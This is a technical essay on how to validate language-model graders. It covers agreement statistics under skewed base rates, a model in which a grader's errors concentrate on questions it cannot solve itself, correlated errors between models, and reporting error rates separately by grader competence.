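When 99% of answers are correct, two raters who mostly say "correct" will agree 88% of the time by chance, so 90% agreement is barely better. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0 for one attribute, even though its raters agreed on 13 of 14 models and nearly all the scores were identical. For another attribute they agreed on all 14, and the paper again reports a kappa of 0, although the formula gives 0 divided by 0 if every score is the same.

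AC1 avoids the collapse by modeling chance differently. Gwet (2008) proposed it as a more stable alternative in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* (Honda and Ohyama, 2020) explains that in this model raters agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and a guess between two categories matches the other verdict half the time. How often raters guess can't be measured from the data, so Gwet approximates the probability that at least one does as 4q(1 − q), where q is the average share of answers the two raters mark correct. This probability is 1 when the categories are balanced and approaches 0 when one dominates. The chance term is half of it, 2q(1 − q). At a base rate of 99% the term is only 0.11, so AC1 is close to the raw agreement rate.

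The weak point is the assumption that raters rarely guess when nearly all their verdicts are the same. A grader that accepts everything, like the one in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, also gives the same verdict every time.

Out of 1,000 answers, the grader in the bottom row of the table rejects 99 of the 990 correct ones and 9 of the 10 wrong ones. Only one rejection in twelve is right, which helps explain the low kappa and would make the grader a poor tool for finding bad answers.

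Whether a low kappa matters therefore depends on what the labels are for. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) asked two people to check that 200 pairs of answers were equivalent in substance. They left out kappa because of how it behaves with skewed labels, and reported 92.0% raw agreement, an AC1 of 0.918 and a PABAK of 0.840. (PABAK is another adjusted kappa, and with two categories it equals twice the raw agreement minus 1.) Both people called 183 of the pairs equivalent, which is what Zhao and colleagues needed to establish. But the two people disagreed on 16 pairs and agreed on only one exception. If one of them called the pair equivalent in each disagreement, kappa would be at most about 0.1, because they almost never picked out the same exceptions.

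*Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a teaching page, suggests avoiding the problem by balancing the number of positive and negative cases when planning the study. That gives a more stable kappa and more wrong answers on which to test the grader. The resulting agreement rate describes the balanced sample and must be reweighted to estimate agreement in normal use.

### Why a better coefficient does not help

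No coefficient calculated from pooled counts can be used to detect a weak group, even if it handles base rates properly. The 200 answers in the earlier example had totals of 98, 12, 30 and 60. Two groups that each had counts of 49, 6, 15 and 30 would give the same totals, but agreement would be 79% and kappa 0.57 in both groups. Agreement, kappa, AC1, PABAK, the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate are all calculated from the four totals, so each has the same value for a grader that is equally good on both groups and for one that is poor on half the questions.

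For the grader with the gap, AC1 is 0.88 on solved questions, 0.46 on unsolved ones and 0.59 overall. The overall AC1 lies between the two group values here, as raw agreement does, but it can also fall outside that range. If agreement is 90% in both groups and the average share marked correct is 5% in one and 95% in the other, AC1 is 0.89 in each group and 0.80 when we combine them. Combining groups with different base rates tends to raise chance agreement for AC1, whereas it lowered chance agreement for kappa.

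Statisticians who study agreement between doctors have long treated this as a reason to analyse groups separately. Honda and Ohyama give the example of a symptom that may be easier or harder to judge depending on how severe the disease is. They consider one value for all groups an appropriate summary only if agreement can reasonably be assumed to be the same in each, and they developed a test of that assumption for AC1.

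No measure of agreement can detect errors that all the raters share, and these errors can also be concentrated in one group. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had language models search 15,600 annual reports of US companies for numerical limits that lenders impose on borrowers, such as a maximum leverage ratio. Some limits appeared only in contracts attached to the reports. When these attachments were counted, the share of reports that each of four models flagged rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points overall, but by about 7 points for reports from 2000 to 2006. Without the attachments, disclosure appeared to rise by about 13 points between that period and 2020–2025, instead of by under 8.

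Across all the reports, disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.30 points, so it was almost no use for detecting this.

### Agreement on rankings and agreement on answers

Some validations compare rankings: the grader scores several candidate models, people do the same, and researchers check whether the models come out in the same order. This averages even more heavily, because each model's score is already a mean over all its answers. In the following example, three models answer 100 questions each, and the grader gets 40% of correct answers and 40% of wrong answers wrong:

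| Model | Correct according to people | Accepted by the grader | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 54 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 46 | 60 |

The rankings are identical, so the rank correlation is 1. But the grader and the people disagree on 120 of the 300 answers, and kappa over all 300 is 0.20. Model B gets exactly the right score because the 20 correct answers that the grader rejects cancel the 20 wrong ones it accepts.

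This works for any grader whose error rates are the same for every model and add up to less than 100%. The share of answers it accepts is then

false acceptance rate + (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate) × share correct

which rises with the share correct. The order survives, but the gaps shrink, here from 20 points to 4. With only 100 questions per model, random variation would often be enough to swap two models that are 4 points apart, so a poor grader needs far more questions to produce a dependable ranking. And if the grader is more lenient with one model than another, extra questions don't fix the order.

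High agreement on individual answers doesn't guarantee the right ranking. Suppose people accept 80 of 100 answers from one model and 78 of 100 from another. If the grader wrongly rejects one answer from the better model and wrongly accepts two from the other, the scores become 79 and 80. The grader agrees with people on 98.5% of the answers but reverses the ranking. When the grader ranks models in the same order as people do, that is reasonable evidence for trusting a leaderboard of models whose scores are far apart, but little evidence for trusting its verdict on any particular answer.

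## Why a grader without a reference answer fails on questions it cannot solve

The simplest explanation for why a grader makes more errors on questions it cannot solve is that, without a reference answer, it has to supply its own. *Competence, Not Accuracy* presents a small mathematical model of this idea, in which the grader first solves the question itself and accepts the candidate's answer only if the two answers match.

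### The hidden-solver model

Suppose a question has k possible answers, one of which is right. The grader's private answer is right with probability c (the grader's competence), regardless of the candidate's answer. If the private answer is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong answers.

When the candidate's answer is correct, the grader accepts it only if its private answer is correct too, which happens with probability c. When the candidate's answer is wrong, the grader accepts it only if it has made the same mistake. It makes some mistake with probability 1 − c, and the chance that it is that particular one is 1 / (k − 1), so

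false acceptance rate = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

The paper measures how well a grader separates right answers from wrong ones by AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect grader scores 1. For a grader that only accepts or rejects, AUC equals (1 + true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate) / 2. Putting in the two rates gives

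AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, for example, solved 26.7% of a set of five-option research mathematics questions. This model of grading predicts that Sonnet would accept 26.7% of correct answers and 0.733 / 4 = 18.3% of wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.542, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Free-text questions have so many possible wrong answers that two independent mistakes almost never match. As k grows, the false acceptance rate falls toward zero and AUC approaches (1 + c) / 2. A grader with the same competence of 0.267 would then have an AUC of 0.63. It would accept hardly any wrong answers but reject 73% of the correct ones.

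In this model, the grader's only errors on free-text questions are on those it can't solve. Say it can solve 80% of the questions, and half of the candidate's answers are correct in each group. It rejects every answer to the other 20%, so it is wrong about all the correct ones and agrees with the human label half the time. Its overall agreement is still 90%. Multiple choice is worse, because a grader with a wrong private answer rejects every correct answer and also accepts some wrong ones. With five options, its AUC on those questions is 0.375.

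The model also fits some of the pairwise results in *No Free Labels*. A hidden solver can only guess when neither answer matches its own, and Phi-4's kappa on unsolved questions was close to zero. However, GPT-4o picked the right answer in about 58% of such pairs, so it must have had some other information or sometimes solved a question during grading that it had failed earlier.

AUC is above 0.5 exactly when c is above 1/k, that is, when the grader solves more questions than it would by guessing. Random noise in the grader's scores doesn't change this threshold, but it pulls AUC towards 0.5, so *Competence, Not Accuracy* treats the formula as an upper limit on AUC rather than a prediction of its exact value.

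### When the grader and the candidate make the same mistake

Solving more questions than chance is necessary in this model, but it isn't enough. The weak assumption is that wrong answers are spread evenly. Many questions have one tempting wrong answer, and models trained on similar data may both choose it. If r is the share of the candidate's wrong answers that match the grader's private answer, then

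AUC = (1 + c − r) / 2

In the mathematics example, evenly spread mistakes give r = 0.183. If r were 0.267, the same as c, AUC would be 0.5. If r were 0.4, AUC would be 0.43 and the grader would tend to rate wrong answers above correct ones, even though it solves more questions than guessing would.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on the second (13% expected by chance). Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Some of this overlap may come from errors in the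 answer keys, which would mark two models wrong for giving the same right answer.

With overlap like this, a grader needs competence well above 1/k. If the grader repeats the candidate's mistake in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, r is 0.6(1 − c), and c exceeds r only when c is above 0.375. On four-option questions, this raises the threshold from 25% to 37.5%. Even 37.5% is optimistic, because it assumes that the grader is as competent on the questions the candidate got wrong as on the rest.

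The same data support the claim that c > 1/k is necessary. A grader below that threshold could still be useful if it made the same mistakes as the candidate less often than chance, but on each leaderboard at least 97.5% of model pairs shared mistakes more often than chance.

Kim and colleagues also found more overlap between models from the same company and, after accounting for that, between more accurate models. So replacing a grader with a stronger one raises c but may also raise r, at least when the candidate models are strong too.

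They then made the hidden solver explicit by using one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it counted shared mistakes as correct, and this effect was often largest for models from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

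Choosing a grader from a different family of models seems to help only a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

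The effect is small because much of the overlap in the models' errors comes from their individual error rates. Two models that each accept 25% of false claims will both accept 6.3% of them if their errors are independent, 11.1% if the correlation is 0.26 and 13% if it is 0.36. Lowering either model's error rate would usually reduce the overlap more than lowering the correlation somewhat.

### Tests of the model

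*Competence, Not Accuracy* tested the formula on answers from Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. Haiku answered three sets of questions: research mathematics with five options, factual questions with free-text answers, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options. The graders were Sonnet and Haiku itself. Each grader's competence is the share of questions it solved when asked directly.

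| Questions | Grader | Competence | Upper limit on AUC | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| GPQA | Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| GPQA | Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 |

Sonnet's grading was at chance level in mathematics, where it could solve few of the questions, and usable on the other two sets. Four of the five results are within the limit, but this is weaker support than it sounds, because the results of any sufficiently bad grader would also fall within it. The mathematics set also had only 210 answers, so sampling error alone is about ±0.08, and the data can't distinguish the predicted 0.542 from pure guessing.

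Haiku solved more of the factual questions than Sonnet but graded the answers less well. Shared mistakes are a likely reason, since Haiku was grading Haiku's answers. If they accounted for the whole shortfall, r would be 0.37 for Haiku and 0.10 for Sonnet. At 0.37, Haiku would have repeated the candidate's mistake almost every time its private answer was wrong, so noise in its scores probably explains part of the gap.

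Only Haiku on GPQA exceeded the limit, by 0.10 AUC. The paper offers two explanations. The first is that the observed AUC is too high. For mathematics and factual questions, AUC compares right and wrong answers only within the same question, but Haiku answered each GPQA question once, so answers to different questions had to be compared. Mixing easy and hard questions can inflate AUC, just as it can inflate pooled kappa. The second explanation is that the competence figure is too low, because seeing a candidate's reasoning may help the grader solve a question it would otherwise fail. The paper states that a competence of 0.66 while grading would be enough to explain the result, but its formula gives a limit of only 0.773 at that level, so a competence of 0.69 would be needed.

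Both explanations are plausible, but together they make the theory hard to refute. If any result above the limit can be explained by saying the grader was more competent than it appeared, only a grader that does well with competence near 1/k would clearly count against the theory.

The paper repeated the measurements with four graders from other developers:

| Questions | Measure | DeepSeek-8B | Qwen-7B | MiMo-7B | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
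|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solved | 14% | 21% | 11% | 8% |
| | AUC | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Factual | Solved | 35% | 33% | 42% | 80% |
| | AUC | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | Solved | 37% | 26% | 42% | 73% |
| | AUC | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

The general pattern held for all four graders, which did badly in mathematics and reasonably well on factual questions. V4-flash is the most informative case because it graded well on the two sets it could mostly solve and badly on the one it could not. It often ran out of space before finishing a mathematics answer, so it may be able to solve more than the 8% measured there. DeepSeek-8B and MiMo-7B show that meeting the threshold isn't sufficient. They solved 37% and 42% of the GPQA questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but graded no better than chance.

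The paper describes the mathematics results as near-random, but two of the graders did worse than random. V4-flash and Qwen-7B had AUCs of 0.31 and 0.32, which means they tended to score wrong answers above correct ones. On five-option questions, AUC can't fall below 0.375 if a grader's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options, but it can if the grader makes the same mistakes that appear in the answers it grades.

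These results also fit the formula less well than the first five. The paper does not apply the formula to the twelve cases in the table, but doing so gives four violations: DeepSeek-8B and Qwen-7B on factual questions, MiMo-7B in mathematics, and Qwen-7B on GPQA. All twelve AUCs mix answers to different questions. In the main experiment, this mixing inflated AUC by 0.12 to 0.19 on factual questions, which would be enough to explain the two factual violations. Overall, the evidence supports a broad link between solving and grading much better than it supports the exact formula.

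### Private answers in graders' written reasoning

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without reference answers. In the cases they examined, graders tended to write out their own solution before reaching a verdict and compare the candidate's answer with it. On hard problems, 39.1% of false rejections (correct answers marked wrong) contained a mistake in the grader's own solution. This is direct evidence that graders judge answers by solving the problem themselves, though most false rejections had some other cause.

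The overall error rates fit the model in one respect. Graders accepted a larger share of correct answers as problems became easier, but their ability to reject wrong answers did not vary consistently with difficulty. A hidden solver would behave similarly on free-text questions, where its competence determines how many correct answers it accepts but has almost no effect on how many wrong ones it accepts.

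But a grader that only solved the question itself and compared answers should also reject nearly all wrong free-text answers, and these graders did not. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a small Llama model but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models more often make visible errors, such as contradicting themselves, whereas strong models make an early mistake and then reason coherently from it. This suggests that graders respond to how convincing a solution looks as well as to whether it matches their own.

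A grader's own answer can affect its grading even when it has a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* replaced correct references with false ones and found that graders often failed to follow the false references when they conflicted with the model's existing knowledge. This is a fault in a grader meant to apply an answer key, but we would expect it if the model still works out its own answer when given a reference.

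### Solving a question does not guarantee grading it correctly

A hidden solver never makes a mistake on a question it has solved, but real graders often do. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, asked 12 models to solve problems and, separately, to choose between a right and a wrong answer to each one. The models chose the wrong answer on 14% to 37% of the problems they had solved, according to the paper's detailed results (its chart gives 14.9% to 35.2%). Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

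In one problem, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on y = f(x). Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly. But as a grader, it preferred an answer that halved the 4 to get the point (2, 2) and a sum of 4, and it criticised the other answer for using (8, 2), the point from its own solution.

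Lucky guesses account for only part of the gap. Qwen2.5-7B solved 32% of the GPQA questions, and guessing among four options would give 25%, so it probably didn't understand many of the questions it got right. It misjudged 44.5% of those. The gap persisted on MATH, a set of competition problems where a guess is rarely right, though it was small for the strongest models. It ranged from 4.7% for the best model to 33.7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

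Supplying the correct answer removed most of the errors. Without it, the 12 models chose correctly in 60% to 82% of cases. The 32-billion-parameter models reached 92.6% to 96.5% when given the answer, and the 7-billion-parameter models reached 82.6% to 91.5%. Lacking the answer is therefore the main obstacle for most of these graders, but small models also have some trouble comparing two solutions when the answer is supplied.

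Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to models solving problems less well while grading than when asked directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its own solution before judging and rewarded it when both the solution and the verdict were correct, which cut its errors on solved problems from 37.3% to 21.1%. Rewarding only correct verdicts cut them to 30.4%, while rewarding only correct solutions raised them to 44.5%. A grader evidently has to learn both to produce a solution and to use it when judging.

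This finding seems to conflict with the explanation for Haiku's result on GPQA, which requires a grader to be more competent when grading than when answering directly. Both could be true of different models and tasks, since a candidate's reasoning might help one grader find the answer and mislead another.

### When checking is easier than solving

The main objection to the hidden-solver model is that people routinely check answers they couldn't have found themselves. Factoring 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm the answer 83 × 97 by multiplying. *RLVE* (2025), a set of training tasks for language models, uses problems of this kind, such as Sudoku, where a short program can check a completed grid against the rules without being able to solve the puzzle. Running code may also expose a bug that a grader would never have noticed by reading it.

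*Competence, Not Accuracy* accepts this and limits its model to questions with a single answer, graded without a rubric or outside evidence. It also acknowledges that quickly checking the units, a boundary case or one step in a proof can make a grader better than the model predicts. For example, a grader can reject a physics answer that gives a speed in kilograms without knowing the right number.

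Even within those limits, factual questions are a problem for the model, because recognising a fact is easier than recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it.

The same difference appears in stronger models. GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time when asked for the scores of NBA games from around 2013. When asked whether a given score was right, it accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the false ones, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.84. A hidden solver with a competence of 0.5 would have accepted only half of the correct scores and had an AUC of at most 0.75.

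A grader that relies on recognition may, however, accept an outdated answer that it would not give when asked, a kind of false acceptance that the hidden-solver model leaves out. When Davidson and colleagues changed one of the invented facts and continued training, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the new and the old one when checking. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder form of this with song charts. They were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later.

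Written proofs give a grader much more to check than a final answer does. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label every step in 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, written by three leading models of the time. GPT-5 accepted correct solutions and rejected flawed ones with an average accuracy of 89.7%, equivalent to an AUC of 0.897. When the three models checked their own solutions, they usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But this comparison favours checking, since a coin flip would judge half the steps correctly even if every step was wrong.

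Other work suggests that a grader can find mistakes in solutions to problems it might fail to solve. According to *Cliff* (2026), Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B solved noticeably fewer problems than the strongest model tested but could still reliably locate the first mistake in a student model's solution. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) describes a problem that gives a + b = 7 and a³ + b³ = 42 and asks for 1/a + 1/b. GPT-4 failed to solve it but correctly approved a solution that derived ab = 43/3 and then 7 / (43/3) = 21/43. Each step is easy to follow once written down. A single approval is weak evidence, though, because a grader that approves everything would also have been right.

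Weak graders of proofs tend to fail by approving nearly everything. Llama 3.3 70B's scores in *Hard2Verify* imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the incorrect ones. The hidden-solver model predicts instead that a grader unable to solve a problem with an open-ended answer will reject almost everything. The proof graders apparently passed a proof because it seemed plausible, without comparing it with one of their own.

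A grader still seems to need some ability to solve the problems. Pandit and colleagues note that the ranking of graders roughly followed their ability to solve hard mathematics problems, and *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) rejected several smaller models as proof graders because they were too inaccurate or favoured particular candidates. Being strong at mathematics is not enough, however. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which uses solutions written by students, Qwen 3.5 Plus differed from the expert mark by at least two points on 26.3% of solutions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on 28.7%. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking Olympiad proofs still relies mainly on experts.

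The hidden-solver model therefore does not hold for answers that a grader can test directly, such as factorisations, completed puzzles and code it can run, for facts it can recognise but not recall, or for proofs whose mistakes are visible in a single step. It holds best for short final answers that do not show how the candidate reached them. In the lease question from *No Free Labels*, for example, a grader can find out that an expense of $3,000 is wrong only by doing the accounting.

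## Splitting results by the grader's own competence

If a grader's errors gather on the questions it cannot solve, anyone validating it can look for them there. An ordinary validation study already has human labels for a sample of candidate answers. The only addition is that the grader has to answer the questions itself:

1. Put each question to the grader several times, without showing it a candidate's answer or the reference answer.
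2. Score every attempt against the reference answer, and count an attempt that never reaches an answer as a failure.
3. Call the question solved if most attempts are correct, and unsolved otherwise.
4. Have the grader mark the candidates' answers in its usual way, in a fresh session that contains none of its own attempts.
5. Calculate the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate separately for solved and unsolved questions.

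A single attempt is a noisy test of whether the grader can answer a question. A grader that solves a question 80% of the time will fail it in one attempt out of five, which puts the question in the wrong group. With five attempts and a majority rule, this happens 6% of the time, and with nine attempts 2%. Repetition also reduces the effect of lucky guesses. A grader guessing at random among four options is right 25% of the time on a single attempt, but is right in a majority of five attempts only 10% of the time. A real model may favour the same option every time, so the improvement could be smaller. The attempts need some randomness, because a deterministic model will give nearly the same answer each time.

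Zhou and colleagues had each of their models attempt every question 64 times. That is more than a simple split requires, but it gives a solving rate for each question. A question the grader solves half the time doesn't belong in either group, so with enough attempts it is better to report errors for several ranges of solving rate.

The way the candidate's answer is presented to the grader can also distort the results. An early version of the test in *Competence, Not Accuracy* showed the grader only the letter of the chosen option, not its text. The grader then appeared unable to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever its competence.

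### Unfinished attempts and familiar questions

Models that reason at length often run out of space before they reach an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, Claude Sonnet was right in 84.0% of the attempts it finished but only 62.6% of all attempts, so it must have left about a quarter of them unfinished. DeepSeek-V4-flash was right in 94.8% of finished attempts and 73.0% of all attempts. *Competence, Not Accuracy* counts unfinished attempts as failures because models tend to run out of space on the questions they can't solve. Leaving those attempts out removes hard questions from the calculation and makes the grader look more competent than it is.

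When results are split by the grader's competence, the treatment of unfinished attempts affects how the hardest questions are classified. If unfinished attempts are excluded, a question the grader never finishes falls into neither group, and a question it finishes only once in five attempts, with a lucky guess, counts as solved.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) did not follow this rule in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They tested 37 models on nine sets of questions, limited each output to 8,192 tokens (word fragments), and discarded every output without a final answer. Their solving rates are therefore probably too high for models that write long solutions. A solving rate can also be too low, if a model fails to finish only because the limit is tight. The sensible choice is to give the grader as many tokens for solving as it has for grading.

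Competence also looks higher on questions the grader may have seen in training. *Competence, Not Accuracy* therefore tested Sonnet on the hard physics, chemistry and biology questions in SuperGPQA, a newer and larger set that models have probably seen less often. Sonnet solved 54.7% of them, 7.9 percentage points fewer than on GPQA-Diamond. Claude Haiku's score fell further, from 54.0% to 35.3%.

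Memorisation may explain only part of these drops. The two sets differ in other ways, as the paper acknowledges, and SuperGPQA questions usually have about ten options instead of four, which makes lucky guesses less likely. For Sonnet, how unfinished attempts were counted made a much larger difference (21.4 points) than the change of questions.

A grader that has memorised an answer can probably use it when grading, so the split may still be accurate on the familiar benchmark, but it can mislead a team that uses it to predict performance on new questions. The grader in the earlier example had 95% agreement with humans on questions it solved and 55% on those it did not. A team that believes the grader solves 84% of questions would expect overall agreement of 89%. If the grader solves only 54.7% of the new questions, agreement will be 77%.

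### Questions in the wrong group

Even careful measurement puts some questions in the wrong group, and this usually makes the gap in agreement look smaller. For example, if the solved and unsolved groups are the same size, their true agreement rates are 95% and 55%, and 20% of the questions in each are misassigned, then measured agreement is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 87% in the solved group and 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 63% in the unsolved group. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 24.

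In general, if a is the share of the apparent solved group that is really unsolved, and b is the share of the apparent unsolved group that is really solved, then

observed gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

Sorting errors distort the results most for strong graders, because they have few unsolved questions. Suppose a grader can solve 900 of 1,000 questions, and each question has a 10% chance of landing in the wrong group. The apparent unsolved group then contains about 90 questions the grader can't solve and 90 it can. If the grader agrees with humans on 95% of the questions it can solve and 55% of those it can't, measured agreement is 94.5% in the apparent solved group and 75% in the apparent unsolved group. The measured gap is 19.5 percentage points, less than half the true gap of 40.

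Epidemiologists face the same problem when they misrecord who was exposed to a risk. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes that such mistakes usually shrink the measured effect if they are unrelated to the outcome, though there are exceptions.

Errors in the answer key can make the gap look larger when the same key is used to split the questions and to label candidates' answers. If the key is wrong and the grader solves the question correctly, the question goes into the unsolved group. When the grader then accepts a candidate's correct answer, that is counted as a false acceptance. Questions that a strong grader consistently "fails" with the same answer are therefore worth checking for errors in the key.

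### Fewer correct answers among the unsolved questions

The main objection to splitting by competence is that questions the grader can't solve are usually hard for the candidate models too. The unsolved group therefore has a smaller share of correct answers, and many common measures change with that share even if the grader is equally good in both groups.

F1 is especially sensitive to this. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that the grader accepts). A grader that accepts everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate p, so

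F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A grader that marks every answer correct without reading it has an F1 score on the "correct" label of 0.95 if 90% of the answers are correct and 0.46 if 30% are. If those were the rates for the questions the grader can and cannot answer, splitting the results by competence would show a gap of 0.49, even though the grader never reads the answers in either group.

A grader that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones also maximises its expected F1 by accepting everything. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves this for a classifier that gives every item the same score. Real graders tend to err towards acceptance. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as graders, the three best graders made about 60–65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers.

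Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, trace the problem to F1 ignoring correct rejections. They point out that raw accuracy and kappa also depend on the base rate. The false acceptance and false rejection rates don't, because the first is calculated only over incorrect answers and the second only over correct ones.

The following example, with 1,000 answers, shows how much difference this can make:

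| Questions | Correct answers | Accepted | Wrong answers | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 560 | 532 | 140 | 42 |
| Unsolved | 90 | 81 | 210 | 126 |

The grader's F1 is 0.94 on questions it solved and 0.55 on questions it did not. If its error rates were the same in both groups, its F1 on the unsolved questions would be 0.72. More than half of the drop therefore comes from the lower share of correct answers in the unsolved group.

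The rest of the F1 gap reflects a real difference in grading. Both error rates double, with the false rejection rate rising from 5% to 10% and the false acceptance rate from 30% to 60%. Still, F1 alone exaggerates the effect of competence.

### Eleven graders with the answer's correctness held fixed

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested this objection on real graders. Eleven models, including Llama 3.1 405B and several versions of Gemini, Gemma and Mistral, answered questions themselves and then graded the answers of three other models. Most of the data came from 1,400 questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice set covering 14 subjects. Each model answered each question once, on a deterministic setting.

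On MMLU-Pro, all eleven graders had a higher F1 on the questions they had solved than on those they had not, with gaps ranging from 0.32 to 0.56. Llama 405B, as a grader, scored 0.89 on the questions it had solved and 0.33 on the rest.

The base rate seems to explain much of this, because the smallest gap belonged to Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, and the largest to Llama 405B. A strong grader fails only the hardest questions, which the candidates mostly fail as well, so its unsolved group contains few correct answers. A weak grader also fails many questions that candidates get right. Llama 405B scored 0.33, which is what a grader that accepts every answer would score if about 20% of the answers were correct.

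Lin and colleagues then divided each group again by whether the candidate's answer was correct. Most graders did better on correct answers than on incorrect ones, whether or not they had solved the question themselves. They also tended to mark too many answers correct. On MMLU-Pro, the share they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct.

To separate the two influences, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation, which measures how strongly two things go together once a third is held fixed. For each answer, G records whether the grader solved the question, J whether its verdict was right, and A whether the candidate's answer was correct. If r is the ordinary correlation between two of these, then

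partial correlation = (r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)) / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)]

The paper's main results cover eleven graders on three sets of questions. The partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of these 33 cases and between 0.3 and 0.5 in the other eight. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to grade is largely independent of its ability to answer.

That conclusion is stronger than the results support, because a weak-looking correlation between yes-or-no variables can accompany a large difference in error rates. In the 1,000-answer example above, r(G,J) is 0.40, r(G,A) is 0.48 and r(J,A) is 0.50, which gives a partial correlation of 0.21. Lin and colleagues would class this as weak, yet the grader makes both kinds of error twice as often on questions it can't solve. Their eleven partial correlations on MMLU-Pro ranged from 0.13 to 0.29, so differences of a similar size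 are quite possible there.

Because each grader attempted each question only once, questions sorted into the wrong group probably lowered the correlations too. A third of the 33 cases come from the writing part of MT-Bench, where "solving" meant choosing the response that people preferred and "grading" meant checking another model's choice. Those cases provide little evidence about questions with a right answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the strongest graders failed so few questions that the unsolved group was almost empty.

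The study does refute using F1 gaps as evidence that competence matters. It also shows that whether a grader solved a question is a poor predictor of any single verdict. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' comparison of whole models, which found a correlation above 0.9 between a grader's solving rate and its average grading accuracy on problems of medium difficulty. Averaging over thousands of answers removes most of the noise in individual verdicts, so the correlation across models can be high even when the correlation across single answers is low.

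Even between models, the relationship between solving ability and grading ability is weaker on hard problems. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one set of hard math problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but the two graded answers to them almost equally well.

A second experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that graders often fail to use their ability to solve a question when they grade answers to it. When the researchers added the grader's own answer to its instructions as a reference, the partial correlation rose by 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. On MMLU-Pro questions they had solved, graders became much better at catching wrong answers, with scores rising from a range of 0.46 to 0.75 to a range of 0.78 to 0.97. They became worse on questions they had not solved, as expected from Krumdick and colleagues' GPT-4o results. Overall, the method helped on MMLU-Pro only for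 graders that solved more than half of the questions.

### Separate error rates, for each candidate model

The simplest way to fix the base-rate problem is to report the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate for each group. Collot and colleagues prefer a single number for choosing between graders, because one grader may be better on one rate and worse on the other. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. In the 1,000-answer example, balanced accuracy is 0.825 on solved questions and 0.65 on unsolved ones, and changing the share of correct answers would not affect either figure.

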